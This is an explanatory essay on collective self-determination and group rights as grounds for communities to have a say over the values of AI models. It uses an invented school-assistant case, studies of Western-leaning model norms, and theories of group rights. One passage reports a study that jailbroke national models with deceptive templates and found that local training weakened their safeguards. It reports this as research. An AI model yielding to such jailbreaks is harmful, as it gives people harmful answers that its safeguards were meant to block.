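# Collective self-determination and group rights as grounds for a say over AI values

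## What does it mean for a people to have a say over AI values?

A language model is a computer program that has learned to produce text from very large amounts of existing text. Assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models, and people ask them for help with homework and contracts, and for advice about work, marriage, illness and family. In its answers, a model recommends some actions, refuses to help with others, and treats certain ways of living as normal. The norms that these answers follow are the model's AI values, whether or not anyone chose them. People across the world use models with such norms, which are trained by a few companies, most of them in the United States and China.

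Collective self-determination is the principle that a group should govern its own affairs. Lawyers and philosophers developed it for colonies, national minorities and Indigenous peoples. Applied to AI, it becomes the claim that a people, a nation, or a language or religious community has a right, as a group, to shape the norms of the AI models its members use.

### How values enter a model

A developer, meaning the company or institution that trains a model and sets its default conduct, begins with pre-training. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, says that in this stage the model processes text in short chunks until it can predict the most likely next word in a sequence. The model picks up some values from the text, although nobody writes them in. Jeripity Venkata (2026) suggests in *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* that the self-help books, relationship forums and therapy transcripts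 in the training text lean heavily towards individualism. A model that has learned the usual pattern of such advice will tend to follow it.

The developer then trains the model to behave in chosen ways, a stage called post-training. Human raters may score the model's answers, and their tastes then shape what it learns to produce. Anthropic also uses written rules, which the model applies during training to criticise and revise its own answers. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic's 2023 list of principles drew on sources as different as the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service. Its successor, *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), by Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, is a long document that mostly describes the character and judgement the company wants, with only a few fixed prohibitions. OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to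 the Model Spec* (2026) concedes that somebody has to make these choices, because intelligence alone does not settle which trade-offs to make in matters of ethics. For example, making a model more capable does not settle how much a daughter owes her parents.

Once the model is on the market, the companies and public bodies that build services on it, called operators, add their own instructions, which users usually cannot see. Askell and colleagues compare an operator to a business owner who takes on a worker from a staffing agency whose norms of conduct take precedence over the owner's. An operator can restrict the assistant to a single subject or turn off its default of giving balanced perspectives on controversial topics (for debate practice, for example). It cannot remove the hard constraints, such as the ban on serious help with biological weapons. Users come after operators, and can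 save custom instructions, ask for blunter criticism, or tell the assistant to stop suggesting professional help when they only want to talk.

A group outside the developer can influence some of these layers far more easily than others. It can publish text in its language, but the developer decides what goes into training. It can comment on the written rules, and OpenAI reports that many changes began as public feedback, though its staff approve every update. The operator's instructions are the easiest layer for a group to influence, since a school authority that acts as operator can write them itself, within the developer's usage policies. Anyone can change their own user settings, but this gives a group no collective control.

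It is unclear how much the accessible layers can achieve. In *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?*, Pourdavood (2026) turned 55 questions from the World Values Survey, a long-running international poll, into requests for advice and told a Claude model which of twelve countries the user was writing from. The model's tone shifted a little, but its substantive position did not. In a separate test using the original survey questions, removing the operator-level instructions produced more refusals but did not change the values in the remaining answers. Jeripity Venkata tested a later Claude model and one model each from OpenAI and Google, and found that naming a country did move the advice towards family and community. The two advice experiments scored answers on different scales, which may explain part of the disagreement. Neither tested an explicit operator instruction to give weight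 to a particular duty, which is a stronger tool than naming a country.

### An invented case: the school assistant

Suppose a country adopts an assistant built abroad for use in all its public schools. The ministry of education signs the contract, acts as operator, and writes a page of instructions about homework and safety. Pupils also ask about other things. A seventeen-year-old girl, the eldest of three, has an offer from a university in a distant city, but her ageing parents depend on her. She asks the assistant what to do, and it advises her to put her career first. Thousands of other pupils get much the same advice. In one region, home to a national minority with its own language, nearly every adult believes that an eldest child owes her parents care before anything else. The developer did not intend to weaken that belief, and the ministry did not think to ask about it.

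The setting is realistic, since Google made its Gemini assistant available to American school pupils of all ages in August 2026 (Jiang, 2026, *Schools Caught Flat-Footed After Google Makes Gemini Chatbot Available to All Students*). So is the advice. Jeripity Venkata's ten dilemmas included a student who wants to leave the degree her parents chose and paid for, and an eldest child with a job offer abroad whose parents are struggling. Both are among the eight topics on which the three models leaned further towards individualism than survey data from the users' countries would predict. One of the two language models that scored the answers gave them an average of about 4.6 out of 5 for emphasis on personal autonomy across all the dilemmas. Because the study relied on ten prompts, machine translation and automated judges, it is fair evidence that the advice leans towards individualism but weak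 evidence of how far.

Researchers who test models already treat the girl's question as one on which local standards differ. *CultureConverse* (2026), a set of tests for East and Southeast Asia, has a category for duties towards parents and elders, including career choices that depend on the family's needs. *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (2026) tests how safely models answer children. Under its criteria for China, an answer loses marks if it coaches a child to defy or directly confront their parents.

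An aunt or a teacher might give the girl the same advice, and nobody would call that a matter for a whole people. But Askell and colleagues observe that because so many people send the model similar messages, its decisions about how to respond "are more like policies than individual choices". A policy on how the young should treat the old, applied in every school in a country, looks much more like something a community might expect to decide for itself.

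### Which group is the "self"?

The groups that might make this claim go by several names. International law gives the right of self-determination to "peoples", a term with no agreed legal definition. A nation is a social and cultural group with its own sense of national identity. It need not coincide with the population of a state, as the Scots, the Catalans and the Québécois show. A cultural community is any group that shares a language, a religion or a way of life, even if it doesn't want to govern itself. An Indigenous people descends from those who lived in a territory before colonisers or settlers took control of it, and remains culturally and socially distinct from the majority in the state where it now lives.

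In *Self-Determination for National Minorities*, the political theorist Alan Patten (2015) distinguishes three conceptions of self-determination, which differ over whose self-government counts.

On the statist conception, self-determination belongs to the state. Other states must not interfere in its affairs, partly for the sake of peace and partly because outsiders tend to misjudge what a society needs. The school assistant therefore raises no problem so long as the ministry chose it freely, but it would if a foreign government had forced it on the country.

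On the democratic conception, the "self" in self-determination is the citizenry. The citizens still need freedom from interference, but they also need institutions through which they take a meaningful part in running their affairs. So if ministry officials bought the assistant without telling parliament or parents what it would teach about family life, the citizens have a grievance even though the state acted freely.

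The nationalist conception also requires that a nation be able to decide its affairs through its own political structures. If the ministry consulted everyone and the majority was content with the assistant, the outvoted minority region would still have a complaint under this conception, but not under the other two.

Patten defends a moderate version. It keeps the democratic requirement, so an authoritarian regime cannot defend itself by appealing to its people's traditions. In ordinary circumstances, it accepts autonomy within an existing state (internal self-determination) as enough, without requiring independence (external self-determination). This version suits the school case well, since a regional education board with authority over the assistant's instructions would go some way toward meeting it without any change to borders.

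Patten finds some support for the nationalist view in how states have treated colonies and Indigenous peoples. Under the UN's 2007 declaration on Indigenous rights, groups that are plainly not the population of any state have a right of self-determination. Defenders of the democratic conception reply that these groups hold the right because states have abused and excluded them, not because they are culturally distinct. Patten answers that Indigenous self-government would then be open to reconsideration once a state treated its Indigenous citizens as equals. The declaration doesn't make the right conditional in this way, and most Indigenous peoples don't accept that it is. He calls the case suggestive rather than decisive. If the democratic conception is correct, a minority with equal citizenship can vote and take part in the national debate about the school assistant, but it has no separate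 claim to a say over the assistant's values.

### What a right adds to a wish

Parents in the minority region may wish that the assistant gave different advice, but a wish alone doesn't oblige anyone to change it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Group Rights* sets out Joseph Raz's widely used formula, which says that a being capable of having rights has one when, other things being equal, some aspect of its well-being is sufficient reason to place someone else under a duty. Most interests don't meet this test. For example, a football club's supporters have an interest in assistants that speak well of the club, but no one has a duty to provide them. The minority would have to show that its interest in passing on a norm of family care is strong enough to place the ministry or the developer under a duty.

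Raz's formula belongs to the interest theory of rights. Under the rival choice theory, a right-holder is someone who can either insist that the other party perform its duty or waive that duty. This test is harder to meet for a group without a council or other way to make decisions. Philosophers also dispute whether a group right belongs to the group itself or to its members jointly.

A legislature could settle some of this by law, since it can grant a legal right to almost any group it recognises. But the law mostly doesn't cover AI norms, and where it doesn't, the claim has to rest on a moral right, the kind people invoke when they argue that the law should change.

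A group right is a right that a group holds as a group. A group-differentiated right, a term coined by the political philosopher Will Kymlicka, is one that a society grants to a particular group and not to everybody. A right can be both, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an Indigenous minority's right to govern itself. If the minority's members are each allowed to fish in certain waters, that right is also group-differentiated, but it isn't a group right because individuals hold it.

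In the school case, the country might let every pupil from the minority switch the assistant off or choose a version with other norms, which would be an individual right. Or it might let the minority's education board set the norms for all schools in the region, which would be a group right. The girl who wants to hear the case for leaving home gains an option under the individual right but may lose one under the group right.

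### Representation, consultation and decision

People who call for a say over AI values often run together demands that differ a good deal in what they ask of others.

One demand is for representation, which means the model should know the group's norms and reflect them in its answers. The Chinese criteria in *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* serve this aim. A developer could train a model to satisfy these criteria fully without speaking to a Chinese family, and could drop them from the next version without asking anyone.

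People who are consulted give their views before someone else decides, and those views can change the decision. OpenAI's public feedback is a form of consultation. So is an experiment that Pourdavood recounts, in which about 1,000 people, all of them living in the United States, used an online platform to help draft principles for a Claude model. The resulting model showed less bias on several measures than one trained on the researchers' own rules.

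The strongest demand is for authority to decide, which itself comes in degrees. New York City announced in September 2026 that its public schools would bar pupils from using generative AI up to the eighth grade, as Chalkbeat's *NYC’s new school AI ban explained* (2026) reported. The city decided whether younger pupils would use an assistant at school, but gained no power over what the assistant tells anyone else. A right to refuse a model is much easier to honour than a right to change one, because the developer only has to withhold it.

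Meeting one demand does not meet the others. An assistant could faithfully represent a minority's views on filial duty even if the minority had no control over it. The minority could also win full authority over the assistant and leave the foreign norm in place because its young people had persuaded their elders to accept it. This would fully satisfy the demand for self-determination but would not preserve the old custom.

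### Who would owe the duty?

A right requires someone who has a duty to honor it. Developers are the obvious candidates, since they control the training and the written rules. The institutions that deploy a model, here the ministry and its schools, write the operator's instructions and can decline to use the product. States regulate both developers and deployers, and a state may owe duties to the minorities within it and to peoples abroad who use what its companies export. Koenig and Rone (2026), in *From tech wars to tech culture wars?*, note that values often enter AI systems unintentionally, while governments and businesses also shape them on purpose. Either kind of influence can support a duty, just as a ministry that buys a textbook is responsible for its contents regardless of who wrote them or why.

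Some institutions, however, have less power to act on a duty than others. According to Rubin's *Google Says Schools Can’t Have Search Without AI*, Google told American schools in the autumn of 2026 that they could keep its search engine only if they accepted its AI tools. Fairfax County in Virginia had already built a browser plug-in that hides the AI answers, and New York City, Los Angeles and Chicago were considering other search engines. A small country's ministry or a minority's school board would have less bargaining power than these last three, which are among the largest school districts in the United States. A duty that falls only on the deploying institution gives the group very little if that institution cannot change the norm and cannot realistically refuse the product.

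The arguments for a collective say share one form. A group has a right over some matter, such as its public culture or the upbringing of its children. The norms of the AI deployed among its members fall under that matter. Therefore someone owes the group something with regard to those norms. A critic can reject the first premise by denying that groups hold such rights, or that this group does. A critic can also reject the second, since a pupil's private question to an AI about her own future may be no more her nation's business than a talk with her aunt. Someone who accepts both premises can still dispute who owes the group something and what they owe. A right over education does not by itself determine whether the ministry or the developer must act, or whether a minority is owed a hearing or a veto.

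## Do AI models carry one society's values into others?

The case for a collective say over AI values depends on two assumptions, that a model's norms come from outside the community that uses it and that they have some effect on that community. Each assumption needs its own evidence, because a model could give advice based on American norms and its users could ignore it.

### How researchers measure a model's values

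Researchers most often test this by giving a model a questionnaire written for people and comparing its answers with those of national samples. In 2023, Durmus and colleagues found a Western lean using a set of global opinion questions, and Atari and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT models answered the World Values Survey most like people in countries culturally close to the United States. Nearly all of this early evidence came from American models, so it didn't show whether models made elsewhere would differ.

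Researchers can give a model a questionnaire that people have also answered and compare the responses directly, but users rarely ask an assistant to rate things like divorce on a scale from one to ten. In a forced-choice test, researchers describe a situation with two defensible courses of action and count how often the model picks each. This is closer to a real decision, but often nobody has put the same scenarios to people. Researchers can also have the model write as it would for any user and judge what attitudes the text conveys. The result then depends on the judge, which is often another model.

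### Chinese models, American answers

In *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave two questionnaires to ten models from Chinese companies and ten from American ones. One was the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, whose 36 statements measure how much weight someone gives to care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity. The other was a set of 19 questions from the World Values Survey on whether acts such as divorce, euthanasia and corporal punishment can be justified. They asked each model every question 20 times, averaged the answers, and compared them with answers from about 1,000 people for the moral questionnaire and about 5,200 for the survey, roughly half of them Chinese and half American.

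They treated each set of answers as a list of numbers and measured how closely a model's list $u$ matched a person's list $v$:

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{\sum_i u_i v_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i u_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i v_i^2}}$$

They first rescaled each list to an average of zero, so that a habit of giving high marks would not count as agreement. A result of 1 means the model and the person have the same pattern of answers, and 0 means their patterns are unrelated.

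All the models answered more like Americans than like Chinese people. On the survey questions, the average gap in similarity was about 0.30, and it was only 0.03 smaller for models made in China. That calculation excludes five models that refused some of the questions, such as those on abortion. Asking in Chinese, or telling the model that it was a Chinese national, made its answers only slightly more like those of Chinese people. On the survey, matching the language or the nationality to the people being compared raised similarity by about 0.04 in each case.

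A few subjects account for much of the gap. The models and the American respondents rated homosexuality and casual sex as more justifiable than the Chinese respondents did, and corporal punishment as less justifiable. On the moral questionnaire, the difference came from care, or avoiding harm to others, which Americans and models rated highest. Haslett and colleagues suspect that one cause is English text, which makes up about half of the web. Chinese developers may also have trained their models on the output of American ones, and post-training that rewards harmlessness may favour an American idea of harm. These explanations are conjecture because the companies keep their training data secret.

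The survey result is firmer than the moral questionnaire result, because the questionnaire separates the two nations poorly. The average Chinese answers to it were slightly closer to those of individual Americans than to those of individual Chinese people. Even so, every model's answers leaned towards the Americans' much more than the average Chinese answers did.

Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) got a different result when they analysed free text. In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, they asked 19 models to describe 3,991 politically relevant people, using whichever of the six official UN languages each model supported. Each model then rated, in a fresh conversation, how favourable its own description was. Chinese models working in Chinese described Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders more favourably than American models working in English did.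 The American models described Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists more favourably.

These findings can both be true. Haslett and colleagues asked about private morality and left out the survey's questions on political regimes, for which they had no Chinese answers. Buyl and colleagues asked about public figures, and a Chinese developer has strong reasons to control what its model writes about them. It could do that without much changing the model's advice on marriage, which would still reflect the training text. The methods also differ, so this explanation is only a plausible guess. Buyl and colleagues had no human sample, so they showed that models differ by origin but not that a Chinese model answers like the Chinese public. For the school assistant, private norms matter most, and on those the developer's home country made little difference.

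### Does a model have stable values to measure?

A measurement of a model's values would be of little use if the model's answers changed with every setting. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models for this with 224 forced-choice scenarios. The scenarios cover seven themes, such as family and work, and put the model in four roles: advising someone, acting as their agent, choosing on their behalf, and judging another person's behaviour. Each answer counts towards one of two axes, which run from obedience to emancipation and from sacred to secular values. A model's score is the share of its answers that fall on the emancipative or secular side.

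The researchers ranked the models separately within each role and checked whether the rankings agreed. Their measure was Kendall's coefficient of concordance, which without its correction for ties is

$$W=\frac{12S}{m^2(n^3-n)}$$

Here $m$ is the number of rankings, $n$ is the number of models, and $S$ grows as the models' rank totals spread apart. $W$ is 1 when all the rankings agree and averages $1/m$ when they are random. Across the four roles, $W$ was 0.74 for emancipation and 0.51 for secular values, compared with 0.25 expected by chance. The models at the top and bottom mostly kept their places, while those in the middle moved a lot. One Russian model, T-Lite, ranked 19th for emancipation in one role and 4th in another.

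The scores were much less stable than the rankings. On average, the models chose the emancipative or secular option 80% of the time when judging someone else's behaviour but only 57% of the time when acting as an agent. Changing the theme moved the average by about 21 percentage points. Some models barely reacted to their role, but another Russian model, A-vibe, shifted by half the scale on secular values. So a girl who asks the assistant whether to leave home might get an answer based on different norms than if she asked it to reply to the university for her, and a ministry that tested only the advice would miss the difference.

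Language mattered less, since the scores of the eleven models that also answered in Russian moved by only three or four percentage points on average. Haslett and colleagues also found that language had a small effect. But in an earlier study with shorter questions and a different theory of culture, Didenko and colleagues found that changing the language often made more difference than changing the model. How much a model adapts to its users' language therefore seems to depend partly on the test.

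GYROval has no human answers, so it cannot show whose values a model shares. The order of its options could also skew the results. An automatic check could identify the emancipative or secular option in 141 cases, and that option came second in 129 of them. The researchers did not reverse the order in the main test, so a model that tends to pick the second option would look more liberal than it is.

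Questionnaires may be even less reliable. Didenko and colleagues cite work by Meyer and colleagues, who gave 29 psychological questionnaires to 56 models. People who agree with a statement usually disagree with its opposite, but the models tended to agree with both. The rescaling that Haslett and colleagues used removes a general tendency to agree, which addresses part of this objection, but questionnaires still don't test how a model behaves when someone asks for help.

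### What should the model's answers match?

To tell whether a model's values match a community's, researchers must measure the community's values as accurately as the model's. Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026) recruited more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore for *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals*. Participants filled in standard values questionnaires. They also chose realistic situations that they considered important and distinctive in their culture, ranked the values at stake in each, and wrote the answer they thought right.

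A person's questionnaire answers barely predicted which of two competing values that person would rank higher in a concrete situation. The predictions were right about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Some of the error may come from the language model that sorted the participants' values into the questionnaire's categories. Still, the result makes national survey averages weaker evidence of what advice people in a country would want.

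Priorities also changed with the subject. Averaged over the four countries, participants put conformity above self-direction on questions of law and social justice, but in decisions about their own lives they gave self-direction about three times the weight of conformity. Advising the eldest daughter to choose for herself may therefore be less foreign in East Asia than a general score for collectivism would suggest. Her parents' needs may still be important, since care for family can fall under other values in the scheme.

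Yao and colleagues asked people what they valued and what they thought their community expected, and the answers differed. When language models played members of these communities, their answers were closer to the perceived expectations than to people's own values in nearly every case. A developer that uses such simulations to adapt a model to a community could end up teaching it what members think is expected of them instead of what they value. Users' ratings of answers, which are often used in post-training, also don't separate values from other qualities. In an existing dataset of conversations about values and controversies, only 11% of users' explanations for preferring an answer mentioned agreement with their values, while 56% mentioned helpfulness.

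### Do national models fit their nations better?

A national model, often called a sovereign model, is built or funded within a country to reflect its language and culture. *Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign LLMs* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared eight such models with two American ones, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's small Llama 3. It used multiple-choice questions in six languages, taken from citizenship tests, school exams and similar sources. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for five of the languages.

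| Questions | National model | Its score | GPT-4o | Small Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | Qwen2-72B (Alibaba) | 85.3 | 81.7 | 45.9 |
| French | Mistral-123B | 95.2 | 98.1 | 81.9 |
| Korean | HyperClovaX (Naver) | 71.7 | 87.6 | 37.9 |
| Thai | Typhoon (SCBX) | 45.8 | 72.7 | 47.1 |
| Norwegian | Nordic-Llama3 (AI Sweden) | 61.4 | 95.1 | 62.4 |

Only the Chinese model did better than GPT-4o on its own country's questions. The Thai and Nordic models are far smaller than GPT-4o, but both are versions of the small Llama 3 with extra local training. Even in that fairer comparison, neither did better than the original Llama 3 on its own country's questions.

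Because a model can know a country's holidays without sharing its norms, Chae and colleagues also asked 15 native speakers to score the models' open-ended answers for cultural fit. In Norwegian, GPT-4o scored 5.0 out of 5, compared with 1.8 for the Nordic model. In Korean, GPT-4o did better on questions about customs (4.8 against 4.3), but HyperClovaX did better at continuing a Korean novel (4.7 against 4.3). Small differences mean little with so few raters, but the Norwegian gap is too large to dismiss.

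The researchers then tried to trick the models into giving harmful answers, an attack called jailbreaking, by combining ten harmful requests with 75 deceptive templates. About 16% of the attempts worked on the small Llama 3, and two to three times as many worked on the Thai and Nordic models built from it. Local training can evidently weaken the original developer's protections.

These models date from around 2024, and stronger ones have since replaced them, so their scores are a poor guide to what a national model could achieve today. But the scores do undercut the assumption that a model built in a country will fit that country's culture. A minority has even less reason to assume that a model built by its state's majority will fit the minority's culture. Whether national models are a good remedy depends on more than cultural fit, because a country may also want control over its model.

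### Does using a model change people?

In the best-known experiment on this question, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (*AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, 2024) asked 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write in English about a favourite food, a public figure and a festival, and to write an email asking their boss for leave. Some participants, chosen at random, saw suggestions from GPT-4o as they typed and could accept them with one key.

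The Indian and American texts were more alike when the writers had AI suggestions. Their average similarity, on a scale with a maximum of 1, rose from 0.48 to 0.54. A simple program trained to tell which country a writer came from was right about 91% of the texts written without AI and 84% of those written with it. On the emails alone, which contained few obvious cultural references, its accuracy fell from 83% to 60%. Better grammar could not explain the change, because the suggestions did not significantly reduce the Indian writers' errors.

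Part of the convergence was general, since the suggestions also made writers within each country more alike. But Indians who used AI moved towards Americans' natural style more than Americans who used it moved towards Indians' style, although both effects were small. Some cultural detail was also lost. Indians writing about Diwali without AI described worshipping the goddess Laxmi and lighting earthen lamps, whereas those with AI wrote more about sweets, gifts and family gatherings.

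It is far less clear whether the suggestions changed anyone's preferences. The model's first food suggestion was always pizza or sushi, and three Indian essays written with AI named sushi as the favourite dish, while none written without it did. Its first festival suggestion was always Christmas, but the share of Indians who chose Christmas was almost the same with AI (5 of 36) as without it (3 of 24). These numbers are too small to show that tastes changed, and someone who accepts "sushi" to finish a paid task may not particularly like it.

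Newer work extends the finding to other languages and shows that AI drafts can move each culture's writing towards the other's. Sakai, Shoda and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email*, had 86 Japanese and 89 American employees write to an imagined boss in their own languages. Each person wrote one email unaided, one with a direct AI draft, and one with an indirect AI draft full of apologies and polite hedges. Unaided, the Japanese wrote more indirectly than the Americans. Both groups moved towards the style of whichever draft they received, and moved most when it was in the other group's usual style.

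That last pattern is partly to be expected, because a writer whose style already resembles the draft has less to change. The researchers also picked the drafts that differed most in style, so the experiment shows that such a shift can happen but not how large it is in ordinary use. When they prompted three leading models in Japanese, the drafts were much more indirect than those from English prompts. At least in politeness, models adapt to the language more than they seem to on the survey questions about morality.

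People can also resist the influence. In *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks*, Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues (2026) showed some of their 149 Indian and American participants a chart of the AI's supposed values before they wrote. This cut the share of text that came from the AI by 20% on average. Without the chart, Indians relied on the AI more than Americans did. Most of the AI's suggestions had no bearing on the values in the chart, so the chart seems to have made people more careful in general without helping them to spot a foreign norm.

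None of these three experiments measured what participants believed afterwards. The nearest evidence is a 2023 experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, in which people who wrote with a model that favoured one side of a social question moved towards that side in their own views. However, the researchers deliberately made the model favour one side, and a change of view on one question is much smaller than a change in how a community raises its children.

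To show that the school assistant had weakened the minority's belief in an eldest child's duty, a researcher would have to follow pupils for years, compare them with similar pupils who had no assistant or one with other norms, and have them give their views without help from an AI. The researcher would also have to allow for television, social media and city jobs, all of which may weaken the same belief. Until someone produces such evidence, a group's claim that AI is eroding its values remains a reasonable fear. The group has a stronger complaint that the model gives its children advice based on norms the group had no part in choosing.

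## Can a group hold this right, or only its members?

The complaint about the school assistant could belong to the community, or it could be thousands of separate complaints from parents and pupils. The remedy depends on which it is. A settings page for each family might resolve the separate complaints, but it would give the community no control over the default norms for every pupil in the region.

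### What must a right-holder be able to do?

On the choice theory, a being that cannot choose whether to enforce a duty cannot have rights. The interest theory does not require this ability, so a group with interests of its own could have rights even if it had no way to make decisions.

Preda (2013), in *Group Rights and Shared Interests*, argues that on the choice theory any collection of people can have rights, provided it has a coherent procedure for making decisions. A church qualifies: if a developer owed it a duty not to let an assistant imitate a priest hearing confession, the church's synod could vote to insist on that duty or waive it. A tribal government could do the same with a duty to keep sacred stories out of a model's answers. The speakers of a language do not qualify as a group, although each speaker may still have individual rights. If a developer owed a duty to all the speakers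 of Breton and offered them money to release it from that duty, nobody could accept or refuse on their behalf.

The philosopher Peter French calls an organised group of this kind a conglomerate. Corlett (1994), in *The Problem of Collective Moral Rights*, lists three features that French uses to distinguish a conglomerate from a crowd: it has procedures for choosing what to do, it holds its members to stricter standards than the general public's, and it has defined roles that give some members power over others. It also remains the same group as members come and go. French concludes that conglomerates are moral persons with rights and responsibilities. Christian List and Philip Pettit reach a similar view on different grounds. They hold that a group is an agent if it can form beliefs and aims and act on them fairly consistently, and that it is a person if it can also take on obligations and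 honour them. A church that signs a contract with a developer meets both conditions.

Corlett objects that the choice theory would deny rights to infants, who cannot choose either. If an infant's interests are enough to give it rights, an unorganised group's interests might be too. But a group, unlike an infant, arguably cannot suffer as distinct from its members, which weakens the comparison.

Unorganised speakers could also organise themselves, though Townsend, in *Being and Becoming in the Theory of Group Agency*, finds a puzzle in Pettit's account of how this happens. People become a group agent by undertaking to reason together, yet undertaking something already looks like the act of an agent. In practice the law can help. According to Newman (2013), in *Value Collectivism, Collective Rights, and Self-Threatening Theory*, the law sometimes recognises a trade union that workers have already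 formed in all but name, and sometimes constructs one, which is then as real as any other group. French speakers in British Columbia have a school board, which took the province to court. The Supreme Court of Canada ruled that eight communities there should get French-language schools, according to its *Case in Brief* (2020). An elected language board could hold rights over AI in the same way, but those rights would belong to the board, and some speakers might not accept that it represents them.

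### A right that belongs to the group itself

French, List and Pettit hold the corporate conception, on which a group has moral standing of its own and holds the right itself. The legal theorists Dwight Newman and Miodrag Jovanović reach the same conception by arguing from the group's interests rather than its agency.

Newman holds that a group's interest lies in whatever makes its life as a community go better. Newman's example is a linguistic minority that controls its own schools. Few members want this control for its own sake, and it gives many of them more work, but it helps the community flourish and so benefits its members indirectly over time. The same could be true of the minority region in the school case. If its education board took over the assistant's instructions, most parents would gain little directly and have more meetings to attend, but the region would gain a way to pass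 on its norms. Counting only each parent's direct gain would miss most of the benefit.

Newman still requires a group to serve its members in the long run, but Jovanović doesn't. He defends value collectivism, the view that a group can have value independent of what it contributes to anyone's well-being. He applies it to nations and to ethnic, linguistic and religious groups, which exist before any law recognises them, but not to companies or trade unions. If the last speakers of a language all preferred to use AI in the majority's language, value collectivism could still support a duty to build a model in their own language, even though none of them wanted it. Newman's view could not support that duty.

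Newman also calls value collectivism a "self-threatening theory". Governments already hesitate to recognise group rights because they fear for individual rights, and a theory that confirms this fear may make them more reluctant. This is a reason not to promote the theory, but Newman accepts that it doesn't make the theory false. His more serious objection is that the stronger claim of value collectivism is unnecessary if his own account can explain minority schooling and Indigenous rights.

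### A right that members hold together

On the collective conception, the members hold the right jointly and it rests on their standing alone. Its most influential version comes from Joseph Raz, who sets three conditions for a collective right, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes in full. In plain words:

1. Some interest of human beings justifies placing someone else under a duty.
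2. The interest is one that people have, as members of a group, in a public good, and they have a right to that good because it serves them as members. A public good is one that everyone in the group can enjoy and that one member's use does not diminish.
3. No single member's interest in the good is enough by itself to justify the duty.

Invented numbers make the reasoning easier to follow. Suppose that adapting a model to a people's language and norms costs 2 million a year, and that each speaker's interest in having it is worth 100 a year in the same currency. Nobody can really price such an interest, and the figures are only an illustration. The interests of $n$ speakers outweigh the cost when

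$$100\,n > 2{,}000{,}000, \qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad n > 20{,}000.$$

If each speaker's interest in having the model is worth 100, one speaker's interest is too small to give anyone a duty to provide it. The interests of 40,000 speakers add up to 4 million, which is enough to create that duty, so the speakers together have a right to the model. The interests of 4,000 speakers add up to only 400,000, which is too little, so nobody has a duty to provide it to them.

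A member of the smaller people cares about her language as much as a member of the larger one, but she has no right because too few others share her interest. She and her fellow speakers would gain the right if the cost fell to 300,000, even though nothing about them had changed, and the larger people would lose it if they shrank below 20,000. A state that had spent a century driving people away from a minority language would therefore owe less to those who still spoke it.

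Adding up interests can also work against a small people. If 5 million members of the majority each have a weak interest, worth 1, in having every school assistant in the country teach the majority's view of family, their combined interests outweigh those of the 4,000 by more than twelve to one. This is why Denise Réaume, a legal scholar, and Yael Tamir, a political theorist, distrust rights that come from adding up interests. People value rights largely because rights protect them when many others would gain from their loss. A right that depends on the total offers less of that protection, and the danger is greatest for people outside the group that holds the right.

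Even so, a group's size is hard to ignore. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that public services in a minority language cost money, and that it would be odd to decide whether speakers have a right to them without considering how many speakers there are.

Réaume herself accepts that numbers matter, but for a different reason. *Education and Linguistic Security in the Charter* (Réaume and Green, 1989) examines a Canadian constitutional right that resembles the school case. English- and French-speaking parents whose language is in the minority where they live can have their children taught in it, but only "where numbers warrant". A school needs enough children to teach social skills and pass on a culture, and a community needs enough people to have a common life in its language. The threshold is therefore the size at which the good becomes possible. Most French-speaking minorities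 had gone largely without their own schools for much of the previous century, and Réaume and Green argue that requiring a thriving community before providing a school would compound the injustice. They would set the threshold at the smallest workable class.

Unlike a school, an AI model can answer one user as well as it answers 40,000, so cost is the only part of this argument for a threshold that still applies. A small people's claim therefore depends heavily on what it asks for. A page of operator's instructions costs very little, so even 4,000 speakers could have a right to one, while a separately trained model might be too expensive.

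### Are an assistant's norms a shared good?

Réaume bases group rights on the kind of good at stake. A participatory good is one that a person can enjoy only if others enjoy it too. Clean air is a public good but not a participatory one, because each person would benefit from breathing it even if nobody else did. Friendship and conversation are participatory. Morauta (2005), in *Rights and Participatory Goods*, explains that the good in such cases is the joint activity itself, such as speaking a native language together, rather than a further product that each person could have separately.

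Réaume argues that if anyone has a right to a participatory good, it must be a group. The duties she has in mind fall on outsiders, who must not interfere and may have to provide support. She does not conclude that a community may force its members to speak its language.

The assistant's advice does not seem to be a participatory good. The girl who asks whether to leave home can benefit from a thoughtful answer even if no other pupil uses the assistant. Whether its norms are even an ordinary public good depends on how the ministry sets up the assistant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* gives the example of radio, which anyone with a receiver could once pick up but digital broadcasters can now restrict. Similarly, the assistant's norms are common to all pupils if the ministry sets one default, but not if each pupil can choose their own.

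The region's custom of family care is a better candidate. An eldest daughter who looks after her parents takes part in a practice her siblings and neighbours also recognise, and she can expect the same care in old age. The custom exists only because many people keep it up. The assistant cannot take part in it, but its advice may make pupils less willing to do so. On this view, the assistant's norms are among the conditions that affect whether a participatory good survives, and the region's claim concerns those conditions.

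Preda thinks this step removes the basis for a group right. Outsiders cannot participate on the members' behalf. For example, many people in Ireland speak Irish reasonably well and want it to last but use English every day, and only they can provide the missing conversation in Irish. Outsiders can, however, provide money and services, and because these can be divided into individual shares, each member could have a right to a share.

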